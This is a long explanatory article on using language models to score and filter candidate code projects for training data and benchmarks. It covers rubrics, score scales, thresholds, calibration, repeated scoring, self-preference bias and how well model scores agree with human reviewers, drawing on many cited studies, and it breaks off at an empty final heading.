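# Using a language model as a code reviewer to filter candidate projects: score thresholds, calibration and circular evaluation

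## What the filter does and where it is used

A code-quality filter selects projects for a dataset. A large language model reads each candidate project's source code and gives the project a score, and the dataset's builders keep the projects that score high enough. Some builders use the filter for training data, the code from which a new model learns, and others for a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing finished models. Both start with far more public code than they can read, and much of it is trivial, broken or badly documented.

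### The steps in order

Suppose a team has collected 1,000 open-source projects for a benchmark of programming tasks. At an hour per project, one programmer would need about half a year to read them all. Instead, the team has a language model score each project from 1 to 10 and keeps those that score 7 or higher.

Each of the 1,000 is a *candidate project*, which may be a whole repository (a project's files together with their history), a program or a single file. Before any model reads them, the team runs a script that checks in seconds whether each project has a licence that allows reuse, a sensible size and tests. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, accepted only projects with a common software licence, at least 10 stars and at least 50 commits. A star is a public bookmark from a user of GitHub, the main host of open-source code, and a commit is one saved change. *Towards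 Realistic Project-Level Code Generation via Multi-Agent Collaboration and Semantic Architecture Modeling* (2025) took projects of 500 to 10,000 lines whose tests run at least 80% of the code. Suppose rules like these leave the team with 600 candidates.

Next, a language model called the *reviewer model* reads each candidate's code and scores its quality using a *rubric*, the written criteria and scale in its instructions. The team keeps every candidate that scores at or above the *threshold*, here 7, and these candidates form the *kept set*. Before the team turns the kept set into benchmark tasks, someone should read a sample of the kept projects and a few rejected ones, because reading only the kept set would not reveal good projects that the filter rejected.

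*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes a real filter close to this scenario. It was used to build a benchmark of refactoring, the restructuring of code without changing what it does. A keyword search found 5,000 candidate commits, and rules on size and file type cut these to about 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scored each commit's message and then its code change, which counted three times as much. The 160 highest-scoring commits went through. Four such runs on different data gave 640 candidates, and the final benchmark has 100, each with a working test environment and valid grading rules. The threshold in each run was the score of the 160th-ranked commit, so a score that passed in one run could fail in another.

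To find out whether a filter worked, a team has to count its mistakes against a reference, usually the *human label*, which is a human reviewer's judgement of a candidate. Suppose human reviewers would call 180 of the 600 scored candidates good, and the filter keeps 150, of which 120 are good. The *base rate* is the share of good candidates in the pool before filtering, here 180 of 600, or 30%. *Precision* is the share of kept candidates that are good by the human label, here 120 of 150, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of good candidates that the filter keeps, here 120 of 180, or 67%. Picking 150 candidates at random would give a precision of about 30%, so this filter does better than chance, but it rejects 60 good ones.

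*Calibration* means matching each score, such as a 7, to a known probability that the project is good. Without it, a 7 means only that the project ranks above projects that scored 6.

### Training data and test items

A bad file that slips through into training data is one among millions, so it dilutes the data slightly. Builders can also check the filter by training one small model on the filtered code and another on the unfiltered code, then comparing the two models.

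Benchmark builders have no such check, and they work with far fewer items. CodeTaste has 100 tasks, so each task carries one hundredth of a model's score. On the part of the benchmark that gives detailed instructions, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini scored 34.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.1%. Replacing three tasks could have reversed that order. The margins of error are more than 8 points either way for both models, which is already a reason not to read much into the gap. But they account only for chance in which tasks were drawn, not for a filter that favours tasks one of the models happens to be good at.

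Such a lean is especially worrying when the reviewer model belongs to the same *model family* as a *model under test*, a model whose ability the benchmark later measures. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models used as judges can show two known biases. *Self-preference* is a tendency to rate their own outputs above their actual quality, and *family preference* is the same tendency towards outputs from other models in their family. *Circular evaluation* is the use of a test whose items or grades were shaped by the model under test or a closely related model.

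### Choosing the items and grading the answers

A benchmark can use a language model to help choose its items or to grade the answers. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one only to help choose items. It started with 1,144 software repair tasks. A language model audited each task by comparing the problem description, the reference solution and the official tests, in order to remove tasks with weak or over-specific tests. People reviewed the results. A further filter removed tasks that were easy for every system in a panel, which left 619. The benchmark grades each answer by running it on the code and recording what passes and what fails.

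*DevBench* (2026) used a model for the second job, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grading each piece of generated code from 0 to 5 separately for relevance and helpfulness. The builders chose Gemini partly because none of the models under test came from Google, and they left out of its input which model had written each piece.

The difference between grading and filtering matters for circularity. A grader that favors models from its own family can directly raise the scores of their answers. A model that only selects items never receives those answers, so it can favor related models only through which items it keeps. Evidence of bias in graders therefore does not by itself show that filters are biased.

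Some benchmarks do not keep the two jobs separate. In CodeTaste, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the five models tested, and it also wrote the code-pattern rules that, together with each project's own tests, determine a model's score. It ranked third on the detailed tasks, which doesn't suggest an advantage, but its rank under rules written by another developer's model is unknown.

### What the filter replaces

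Counting a project's stars is the quickest substitute for reading it. BigCode, an open research community, tested this in *SantaCoder* (2023) by training one model only on code from repositories with at least five stars and another without that condition. The star rule removed over 60% of the data and lowered pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem succeeds, by 3–6% in all three programming languages. The gap opened early in training, which suggests that the smaller amount of data was not the only cause. *OpenCoder* (2024) repeated the comparison with two models of 1.5 billion parameters and again found the star-filtered one worse. It attributes this to starred code being less varied, though possibly cleaner.

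Stars can also be bought. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024, and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. Sellers usually offer batches of 50 or 100, so even the smaller batch is enough to pass a 10-star minimum. Genuine popularity can also be a drawback in a benchmark, because the models being tested have probably trained on a popular project's code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code review benchmark, gives high-star repositories a lower selection score for this reason.

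A good result is harder to buy under hand-written rules, but the rules catch only what their writers managed to define. One rule in the SantaCoder experiments kept files with a comment-to-code ratio between 1% and 80%. It removed a fifth of the data and improved results on one standard test by 0–2%, while some results on another fell. Such a rule measures the amount of commenting and can't distinguish correct comments from wrong ones. *Seed-Coder* (2025) turned to model-scored training data because large collections of rules come to conflict with one another and need separate upkeep for each language.

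Human review remains the reference, but it is expensive. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, has 2,294 tasks. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), OpenAI hired 93 developers to weed out tasks with unfair tests, producing a subset of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. Smaller projects still review candidates by hand. For *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), annotators inspected every candidate library and ran its tests before accepting it. Manual review is practical for a shortlist, but not for the tens of millions of files in a training set.

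### From a labelling shortcut to a routine step

The best-known early use of a language model to filter code came from Microsoft Research. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had over 35 million samples of Python code and suspected that most of them taught little. To "avoid tedious human-annotation efforts", they used GPT-4 to label about 100,000 samples, well under 1% of the collection, by their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict GPT-4's labels, and used this cheaper model to filter the whole collection.

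A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. When trained on the filtered code, it reached 17.68% in fewer than half as many steps.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) applied the same two-stage method to web pages. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A small model trained on those scores then filtered the remaining pages, keeping those that scored at least 3.

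Wei, Han and Samdani (2024) objected in *Arctic-SnowCoder* that filtering for educational value favours code that looks like textbook exercises, and so favours simple benchmarks. In their trial, further training on code with high educational scores raised a model's HumanEval result from 17.1% to 19.5%. On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, the result fell from 33.9% to 27.8%, lower than after the same amount of training on randomly chosen code. Both results rose when the training code was chosen by a filter that had learned from a mixture of good code files and worked instructions. So the gain from a filter depends on how its rubric or examples define good code.

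Later work still filtered code by educational value. *SmolLM2* (2025), from Hugging Face, introduced Stack-Edu, which applied the 0–5 scale and the threshold of 3 to a large body of code. Stack-Edu started with the 15 largest programming languages in an existing collection, about 450 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each language had its own classifier, trained on 500,000 samples scored by Llama3-70B-Instruct. Filtering left about 125 billion tokens. In test runs, the Python result rose from 20.7 to 25.6 and the C++ result from 16.7 to 24.8, while Java did better with a threshold of 2.

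Other teams then reused the Stack-Edu classifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025) used them to rank code and sampled from the top 20% of each language. *IMU-1* (2026) kept Python files scoring above 3.75 in the first stage of training and above 4.1 in the second.

Benchmark builders adopted model scoring over the same period, though they often score the task as well as the code. *SWE-rebench* (2025) trained a Qwen model on more than 3,800 examples from SWE-bench Verified, which hired developers had annotated, and used it to help label 21,336 new tasks. It publishes the labels with the tasks and leaves the filtering to users. The stricter *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) has three models from different developers rate each problem description and keeps a task only if all three rate it adequate.

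By 2026, scoring by a model was a standard step in both kinds of pipeline, but the evidence for it is less clear than its wide use suggests. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and of generated code, and found that few studies vary one property of the data while holding everything else constant.

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* and decided against the filter. They first cleaned their Python files with a linter, a conventional program that checks code against style rules. They then had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct score each file from 0 to 10 on ten criteria and dropped everything below 6. The scoring gained less than one point on HumanEval over the linter alone. Having the same model rewrite the files took 22% more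 computing power than having it score them but gained more than ten points, so they kept the rewriting instead.

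## How the reviewer model arrives at a score

A reviewer model writes text, and a script extracts the score from it. The score depends on the rubric, the scale, whether the model explains itself before or after rating, and how many times the team repeats the question. ByteDance's team published nearly all of these details for *Seed-Coder*, a family of code models with 8 billion parameters, so readers can follow its filter from start to finish.

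### Seed-Coder's scorer

The team first removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut the raw data by about 98%. It then sampled 222,066 files in 21 languages, with about 27,000 in Python and 7,000 to 10,000 in each of the others. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored the files one at a time. Its prompt held the file, the name of the language and four criteria:

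- Readability: comments, good names and consistent formatting.
- Modularity: short functions that each do one clear job.
- Clarity: little repetition, few leftover debugging prints and no large blocks of commented-out code.
- Reusability: no syntax or logical errors, little hard-coded data, and enough functionality to be useful in another project.

A rule that comes before the criteria requires the model to give 0 to any file that is mostly configuration or data, has almost no logic, or came from a code generator. For other files, the model writes a brief explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, so that a script can find it. The script keeps the rating and discards the explanation.

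Correctness is only one item under reusability, so most of the rubric rewards tidy code. The model also reads the file without running it. *Seed-Coder* includes a well-commented, neatly laid out Python function that should turn a temperature into a message. Its first condition requires the temperature to be below 0 and above 1 at the same time, so the function never prints "Freezing". The paper uses this example to argue that hand-written rules miss such errors. A reviewer model will also miss them unless it follows the logic as well as the layout.

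As in FineWeb, the team then trained a much smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict DeepSeek's score from the file. Because this regression model outputs a number rather than a pass or fail, the team could choose the cut-off afterwards. The team dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of the files and kept about 1 trillion tokens in 89 languages. The model's training data included no scored examples for 68 of those languages.

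On 1,178 test files, the small model's predictions differed from DeepSeek's scores by 0.91 points on average. The average error rises to 1.37 when all eleven possible scores count equally, however rare they are. The team also found that files covered by the zero rule were still hard to recognise. A low score threshold is meant to remove those files, so the model is probably worse at filtering than the 0.91 average suggests.

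Before choosing DeepSeek-V2-Chat for its balance of efficiency and accuracy, the team compared its scores with those of DeepSeek-Coder-33B and GPT-4 Turbo, using GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. The team found the three models' scores consistent, both file by file and in overall distribution, apart from slight disagreement about which files deserved a zero. This agreement supports the choice of model, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The comparison included no human labels, and all three models, two of which come from the same developer, could be wrong in the same way.

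### One overall score or several

When the prompt calls for only an overall score, how much each criterion counts is left to the model. A file that scores 7 with *Seed-Coder*'s prompt could be fairly good on all four criteria, or it could have excellent formatting and a serious bug.

Thillen and colleagues took the other route when they filtered commits for CodeTaste. For each code change, the model gave seven numbers between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combined them:

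score = (0.8 × refactoring + 0.2 × complexity) − 1.5 × (0.4 × mixed + 0.2 × risky + 0.1 × uncertain + 0.15 × trivial + 0.15 × automated)

"Refactoring" is the likelihood that the change preserves the program's behaviour. "Mixed" is a penalty for combining refactoring with new features or bug fixes, "risky" covers evidence of altered behaviour, and "automated" covers signs that a tool made the change. A commit with 0.9 for refactoring, 0.5 for complexity and no penalties scores 0.82. If the model also gives it 0.5 for "mixed", the score drops by 0.3 to 0.52.

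Separate scores let the builders see why a candidate failed and change the weights without running the model again, though the weights are still their own judgement. It is also unclear which model did the scoring. Thillen and colleagues name Claude Haiku 4.5 in their text but Sonnet 4.5 in the heading above the printed prompt for code changes. This matters because Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the models under test.

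Sub-scores from a single call are less independent than they look. Teachers who like an essay overall tend to mark up its grammar as well, which researchers on human rating call a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 language models on scoring student essays and found that sub-scores from a single call reflected a common impression. Scoring each dimension in its own call halved the effect. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding research papers, also scores each dimension separately, so that one odd score can't affect the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call by default for similar reasons.

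The drawback of making four calls per file is cost. ByteDance would have needed almost 890,000 calls instead of 222,066. A benchmark with 600 candidates would need 2,400, which most teams can afford.

### The width of the scale and the meaning of its levels

A model that gives a project 7 out of 10 may not give it 3.5 out of 5, even though the two scores are equivalent. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales, changing nothing else. After they converted the grades to a range of 0 to 100, the average for 175 programming answers was 85.1 on the 0–5 scale, 82.9 on 0–10 and 84.1 on 0–100.

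Individual grades changed more than one would expect from the averages. Between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, 8% of the programming grades changed by more than 10 points out of 100. With a scale from 0.3 to 0.7, 19% did. Ranges with unusual endpoints gave the worst results. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, over 80% of grades across six benchmarks changed by more than 10 points. Kim and colleagues also found that grades changed more on tasks that call for judgement than on tasks with a checkable answer. Rating a project's code quality is closer to the judgement tasks, because there is no correct answer to compare with. A threshold chosen on one scale therefore needs to be rechecked if the scale changes.

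It is less clear which scale is best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items from six benchmarks, covering qualities such as toxicity, truthfulness and the quality of summaries. Agreement between the two groups, measured by a coefficient that equals 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. On one of the six benchmarks, however, the 0–10 scale did best. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared ranges and not the number of available levels.

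In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten models with human raters on the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and found that finer scales did better. The average error, converted to a seven-point scale, was 0.44 points for scales of 0–1 and 0–100, and 0.55 for scales of 1–7 and −3 to 3. The −3 to 3 scale did especially badly on toxicity, probably because zero looks like "neutral" and not like the middle of the range. Neither study settles the matter for code, but both give a reason to avoid unusual ranges. A coarse scale also makes the threshold hard to adjust finely. If most projects score 3 or 4 out of 5, moving the threshold by one level adds or removes a large share of the pool.

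Apart from the zero rule, *Seed-Coder*'s prompt describes only the ends of the scale, with 1 as the lowest quality and 10 as the highest. It gives no criteria for telling a 6 from a 7. An *anchored* scale describes every level. On such a scale, a 7 might mean that the main functions have tests and that a new contributor could change the code without help.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a short prompt with a long one that included such descriptions, worked examples and a step-by-step procedure. The long prompt raised agreement with the human raters on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect, but made almost no difference on sentiment. Because the long prompt changed several things at once, the gain can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

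In a second task, the models judged whether answers to difficult questions were correct. The prompt barely affected their accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors they made. Wrong answers accepted as correct made up 81.3% of the errors with the short prompt and 52.4% with the long one. A more detailed rubric can therefore make a reviewer model stricter without making it more accurate, which would change the number of projects that score above a filter's fixed threshold.

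Builders can also anchor a scale with an example. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has the model score one reference answer from the same category, then includes that answer and its score in the prompt for each new answer. In a code filter, the reference could be a known project. A reference score from the model itself can only make its scoring steadier, and correcting a model that scores everything too high requires a human score for the reference.

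### The explanation and the number

A language model writes from left to right, so its explanation can influence a rating only if the explanation comes first, as it does in *Seed-Coder*. In the CodeTaste prompt for code changes, the model writes five of its seven scores, then a paragraph of reasoning, and then the other two scores. The reasoning can't have influenced the first five scores, and the model may write it to fit them.

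Whether an explanation helps depends partly on how the script reads the score. Just before the model writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose these are the probabilities for two projects:

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Most likely number | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7 | 7.3 |
| Project B | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0% | 7 | 6.2 |

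If the script takes the most likely number, which is usually the one the model prints, both projects pass a threshold of 7. If it multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results, only A passes. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for this weighted average in general because taking only the most likely number discards the rest of the distribution.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested both readings with four models on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The weighted average picked the better answer more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason is that the most likely number often produces ties. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both answers the same number in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. Ties are also awkward for a filter, because projects with the same score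 must pass or fail together.

Wang and colleagues also found that writing an explanation first makes the probabilities cluster around one number. For GPT-4o, the typical spread fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The weighted average then adds little, and in 30 of 40 cases it was more accurate without an explanation. The results were mixed for a script that reads the printed number. On one test set, an explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 69.6%. These are older models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models that reason before they answer and found that less reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor strictness. So the best argument for an explanation may be that people can read it when they check the filter's decisions.

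The probabilities behind a rating are useful for ranking projects but are a poor measure of certainty. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model compared 490 pairs of answers. Most of its token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2, and they missed the actual win rates by 0.27 on average. When the model instead wrote a probability in its answer, the average error was 0.12. Some providers don't expose token probabilities. Anyone who reuses a score therefore needs to know where it came from. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that a benchmark report give at least the range of the scale, the rule for extracting the score, and whether the score came from token probabilities or from the printed label.

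### Noise between runs

With the usual settings, a model picks each token partly at random, so the same file can get a 7 on one call and a 6 on the next. *Seed-Coder* describes only one rating per file. Training the small scorer removes some of that noise, because a regression model learns roughly the average score of similar files. If DeepSeek consistently scores a certain kind of file too high, the small model learns to do the same.

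For its general-purpose language model, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the Chinese online retailer JD.com had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct score each code sample ten times and kept the lowest score. It then trained a 3-billion-parameter regression model on those scores, much as ByteDance did.

The team said it took the minimum of ten scores to reduce the effect of randomness, but doing so also lowers the scores. Suppose a file gets a 7 on 80% of calls, an 8 on 15% and a 6 on 5%, for an average of 7.1. With a threshold of 7, it passes on a single call 95% of the time. Under the minimum rule, it passes only if none of the ten calls gives a 6, which happens about 60% of the time. With twenty calls, it would pass 36% of the time. The rule is hardest on files whose scores vary. The median of the ten scores would be less sensitive to a single low rating.

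Some evidence favours caution. Wang and colleagues tried a near-minimum reading, in which an answer gets a low score if the model assigns that score even a 1% chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method picked the better answer in 79.2% of cases on one test set, compared with 73.9% for the median. With GPT-4o the difference was less than a percentage point, and on another test set the median did slightly better.

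JD.com classed code samples scoring between 2.5 and 6 as medium quality and those scoring above 6 as high quality. It required a score above 7 for code that a language model had rewritten. These figures can't be compared with ByteDance's, because the reviewer model differs and each training score is the lowest of ten.

Repeated calls make a score more consistent but not necessarily correct. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough to get most of the consistency, and that averaging more of them did not make the models as accurate as a trained human rater. Combining different models helps more. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three models, the average deviation from the human ratings fell by 35% to 37%.

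### From files to a whole project

Both of these scorers rate single samples of limited length. JD.com built its scorer for inputs under 32,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 lines of code, and many repositories are far larger. A team that wants to select whole projects needs a way to combine the scores of a project's parts into one score.

The simplest way to score a repository is to average the scores of its files, which is how ByteDance's team selected repositories for its long-context training. To choose the 140,000 repositories from which it took commits, the team used criteria such as at least 100 stars and 100 days of maintenance instead of model scores.

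An average can hide a fault in the file that matters most. Two projects might each have 20 files, with 19 scoring 8 and one scoring 1. In the first project, the bad file is the core module, which holds 40% of the code and which every other file depends on. In the second, it is a throwaway script with 1% of the code.

| Way of combining the scores | Core module is broken | Throwaway script is broken |
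|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| Lowest file score | 1 | 1 |
| Average weighted by lines of code | 5.2 | 7.93 |

With a threshold of 7, both projects pass on the plain average and fail on the lowest score. Only the weighted average separates them, and it too would fail if the core module were short. The number of other files that import a module would be a better guide to its importance than its length.

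*Seed-Coder*'s zero rule causes another problem if a team applies it to whole projects. A configuration file is poor training material, but a good project may need several. If ten source files score 8 and five configuration files score 0, the project averages only 5.3, so a project average should exclude configuration files.

Reading a random sample of files takes less compute than reading them all, but a sample of five files out of 20 will miss the core module 75% of the time. The sample should always include the files that the rest of the project depends on. Even scoring every file separately can miss faults between files. If one file calls a function in another with the wrong arguments, both files may look fine on their own.

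A method that needs even less computation is to give the model only the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from the 15,000 most downloaded Python packages. A language model reads each README and excludes repositories that are unsuitable for training, such as tutorials and projects with very little source code. This is a sensible way to identify the kind of project but a weak test of code quality, since a well-written README can accompany bad code.

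The most thorough option is an agent, a language model that can open files, search the code and run commands over many turns. An agent could find the core module, follow calls from file to file and run the tests. Several pipelines from 2026 run agents on whole repositories, but for purposes other than scoring. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that selects repositories by fixed rules, such as a minimum of 10 contributors. A Claude Code agent then explores each repository for up to 150 turns to answer questions about the code. Thillen and colleagues gave an agent up to 90 minutes and $5 per repository to set up a working test environment.

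Parts of a rubric for such a reviewer already exist. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about repositories, requires the agent to be able to trace every important claim to evidence it has collected, including file and line numbers. The quality instructions in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tell the reviewer to compare code with its repository's conventions and to keep remarks on style separate from the verdict on whether the code works. With these rules, a person could check the reviewer's score without reading the whole project.

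At $5 per project, reviewing 600 benchmark candidates this way would cost $3,000, and reviewing ByteDance's 140,000 repositories would cost $700,000. An agent also chooses which files to open and may choose differently on each run, so its scores could vary more than those of a model that reads one fixed file.

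## How well the scores agree with human reviewers

A reviewer model can give a project the same score on every run and still disagree with the human reviewers it replaces. Models rank the readability of finished projects much as people do, but they are worse at predicting which of two pieces of code a developer will choose, and they reject a lot of correct code. Most of the comparisons use short snippets and models from 2024 and 2025, so they are more reliable evidence of which errors can occur than of how often they will.

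### Agreement on finished projects

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison closest to a project filter. The benchmark gives coding agents 20 assignments from university programming courses, many of which require a complete repository. Tests determine 80% of an agent's score, and a code review determines the other 20%. Scripts do part of the review, and a language model rates readability and checks rules too subtle for a script. In an assignment to build a bookstore management system, for example, the model checks that the program doesn't keep its main data permanently in memory.

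To check whether these reviews were reliable, Lu and colleagues had several human annotators independently review the same submissions using the same criteria. They averaged the annotators' quality scores and took a majority vote on rule violations. They report that the model's quality scores correlated strongly with the human averages, and that its judgments on rule violations matched the majority vote in 85.2% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.710.

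*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. Chance matters because agreement is easy when nearly every project deserves the same verdict. If 90% of submissions follow the rules, a model that approves everything will agree with human reviewers 90% of the time without reading any code. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

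Chance agreement is the rate at which two reviewers would agree if each kept their own overall approval rate but chose which cases to approve at random. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the model that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0. Chance agreement calculated from the ProjDevBench figures is about 49%, and the model's kappa is 0.71. Researchers conventionally call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but the model still disagreed with the majority on about one case in seven.

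Explicit rules are also easier to check than overall quality. The readability scores are closer to what a filter uses, but a correlation leaves out something that a filter needs. It shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores whether they sit at the same level. Suppose human reviewers and a model score five projects:

| Project | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
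| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 10 |

The correlation is 1 because the model always scores exactly two points higher than the human reviewers. But with a threshold of 7, the human reviewers would keep two projects and the model would keep four. The kappa for these keep-or-reject decisions is only 0.29. This shift would not affect a filter that keeps a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, as CodeTaste's did. A team that uses a fixed threshold needs calibration to know what each score means.

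A high review score doesn't show that the code works, either. On the assignments that agents had to build from scratch, Gemini 3 Pro running in Google's command-line tool got the highest review score, 94 out of 100, but scored only 36 out of 100 on the tests. Review scores tended to rise with test scores across the benchmark (a correlation of 0.68), but a filter that only reads code could still keep a tidy project that fails most of its tests.

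The paper's text does not give the number of submissions in the human comparison or the name of the reviewer model. The agents under review ran on 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What developers choose

The ProjDevBench annotators worked from set criteria. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) instead studied choices that users of coding tools made for their own purposes. Each user saw two suggestions from different models and picked one. The data include about 500 choices in each of three settings: completing code at the cursor, editing a selected passage on instruction, and answering a programming request in a chat.

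Thirteen judge models tried to predict these choices. The newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The best judge in each setting was right 68% of the time on completions, 67% on chat and 56% on edits, compared with 50% for guessing. A different model came first each time, and models trained specifically as judges did not reliably beat general-purpose ones.

These percentages include only pairs where the judge made the same choice after the two suggestions were swapped. Many verdicts changed with the order, and counting those as errors lowers Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on completions from 68% to 56%. The higher figures are more relevant here because this order effect can't occur when a filter scores one project at a time.

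To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the suggestions in each pair on ten qualities per setting. They then estimated how much each quality influenced the developers' choices and how much it influenced each judge's. Eight of the 30 qualities had significantly different weights. The main gaps were these:

| Setting | Judges gave too much weight to | Judges gave too little weight to |
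|---|---|---|
| Completing code | Matching the expected behaviour and logic | Explicit, self-explanatory code |
| Chat | Detailed explanations of the code | Solutions suited to the specific domain |
| Editing code | Different things for different judges, such as coding standards for GPT-4o | Explicit, clearly documented code |

In one completion task about stock prices, one suggestion spelled out the starting case and the other left it implicit. The developer chose the explicit version. Of the eight judges whose verdict didn't depend on the order of the suggestions, five preferred the implicit one.

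The low weight on clarity is a concern for filters, because rubrics such as *Seed-Coder*'s are largely about readability. The prompts in this experiment only told judges to consider factors such as relevance, accuracy and style, so a rubric that defines readability might narrow the gap. The developers' task also differed from filtering, because someone choosing a completion wants code that fits the open file and may not care whether a stranger would find it well made. The results are therefore good evidence that models and developers weigh qualities differently, but they don't provide an error rate for project filters.

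### Correct code that models reject

Tests can largely determine whether a program works, whereas preferences are partly a matter of taste. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) took more than 700 short tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with known bugs, and paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models from 2024 and 2025, which could not run the code, read the task description and one solution at a time and judged whether the solution met the description.

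Each model worked with three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected version. The table gives the percentage of correct HumanEval solutions that each model rejected:

| Reviewer model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
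| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |

Even with the shortest prompt, which asked only for a verdict, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions. Adding a request for an explanation had mixed effects, and false rejections fell slightly for Gemini and Mistral. When the prompt also asked for a fix, on all three test sets every model rejected more correct solutions than it did with the verdict-only prompt. The increase was largest for GPT-4o, whose false rejection rate on MBPP rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

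However, the longer prompts usually let fewer bugs through. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval solutions with the shortest prompt and none with the longest. At these rates, in the earlier example of 600 candidates, of which 180 are good, the shortest prompt would keep about 133 good projects and 10 bad ones, for a precision of 93% and a recall of 74%. The longest would keep 48 good projects and no bad ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 27%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompt also made models stricter.

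Jin and Chen also sorted the models' explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Most made false claims about what the code does. Nearly half alleged a logic error, often without giving an input that would make the code fail, and 13% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

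Explanations were unreliable even when the verdict was right. When a model given the longest prompt correctly rejected buggy code, its explanation nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong output, but identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. Anyone checking a filter by reading its explanations should therefore compare them with the code.

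Running the code prevented many false rejections. When a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on a set of tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either made no difference or broke something. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, with a small rise in accepted bugs for most models. Part of this gain was guaranteed, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which a correct solution passes by definition. A candidate project usually comes with only its developers' tests, which may be weak. It still makes sense to run them before rejecting a project for a bug reported by the reviewer model.

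These rates don't translate directly into quality scores. Some task descriptions are ambiguous, so a few of the rejections may be based on a reasonable reading of the task. A filter also uses a score instead of a yes or no, and an imagined bug might lower a project's score by one point or five.

### Surface changes and prompt wording

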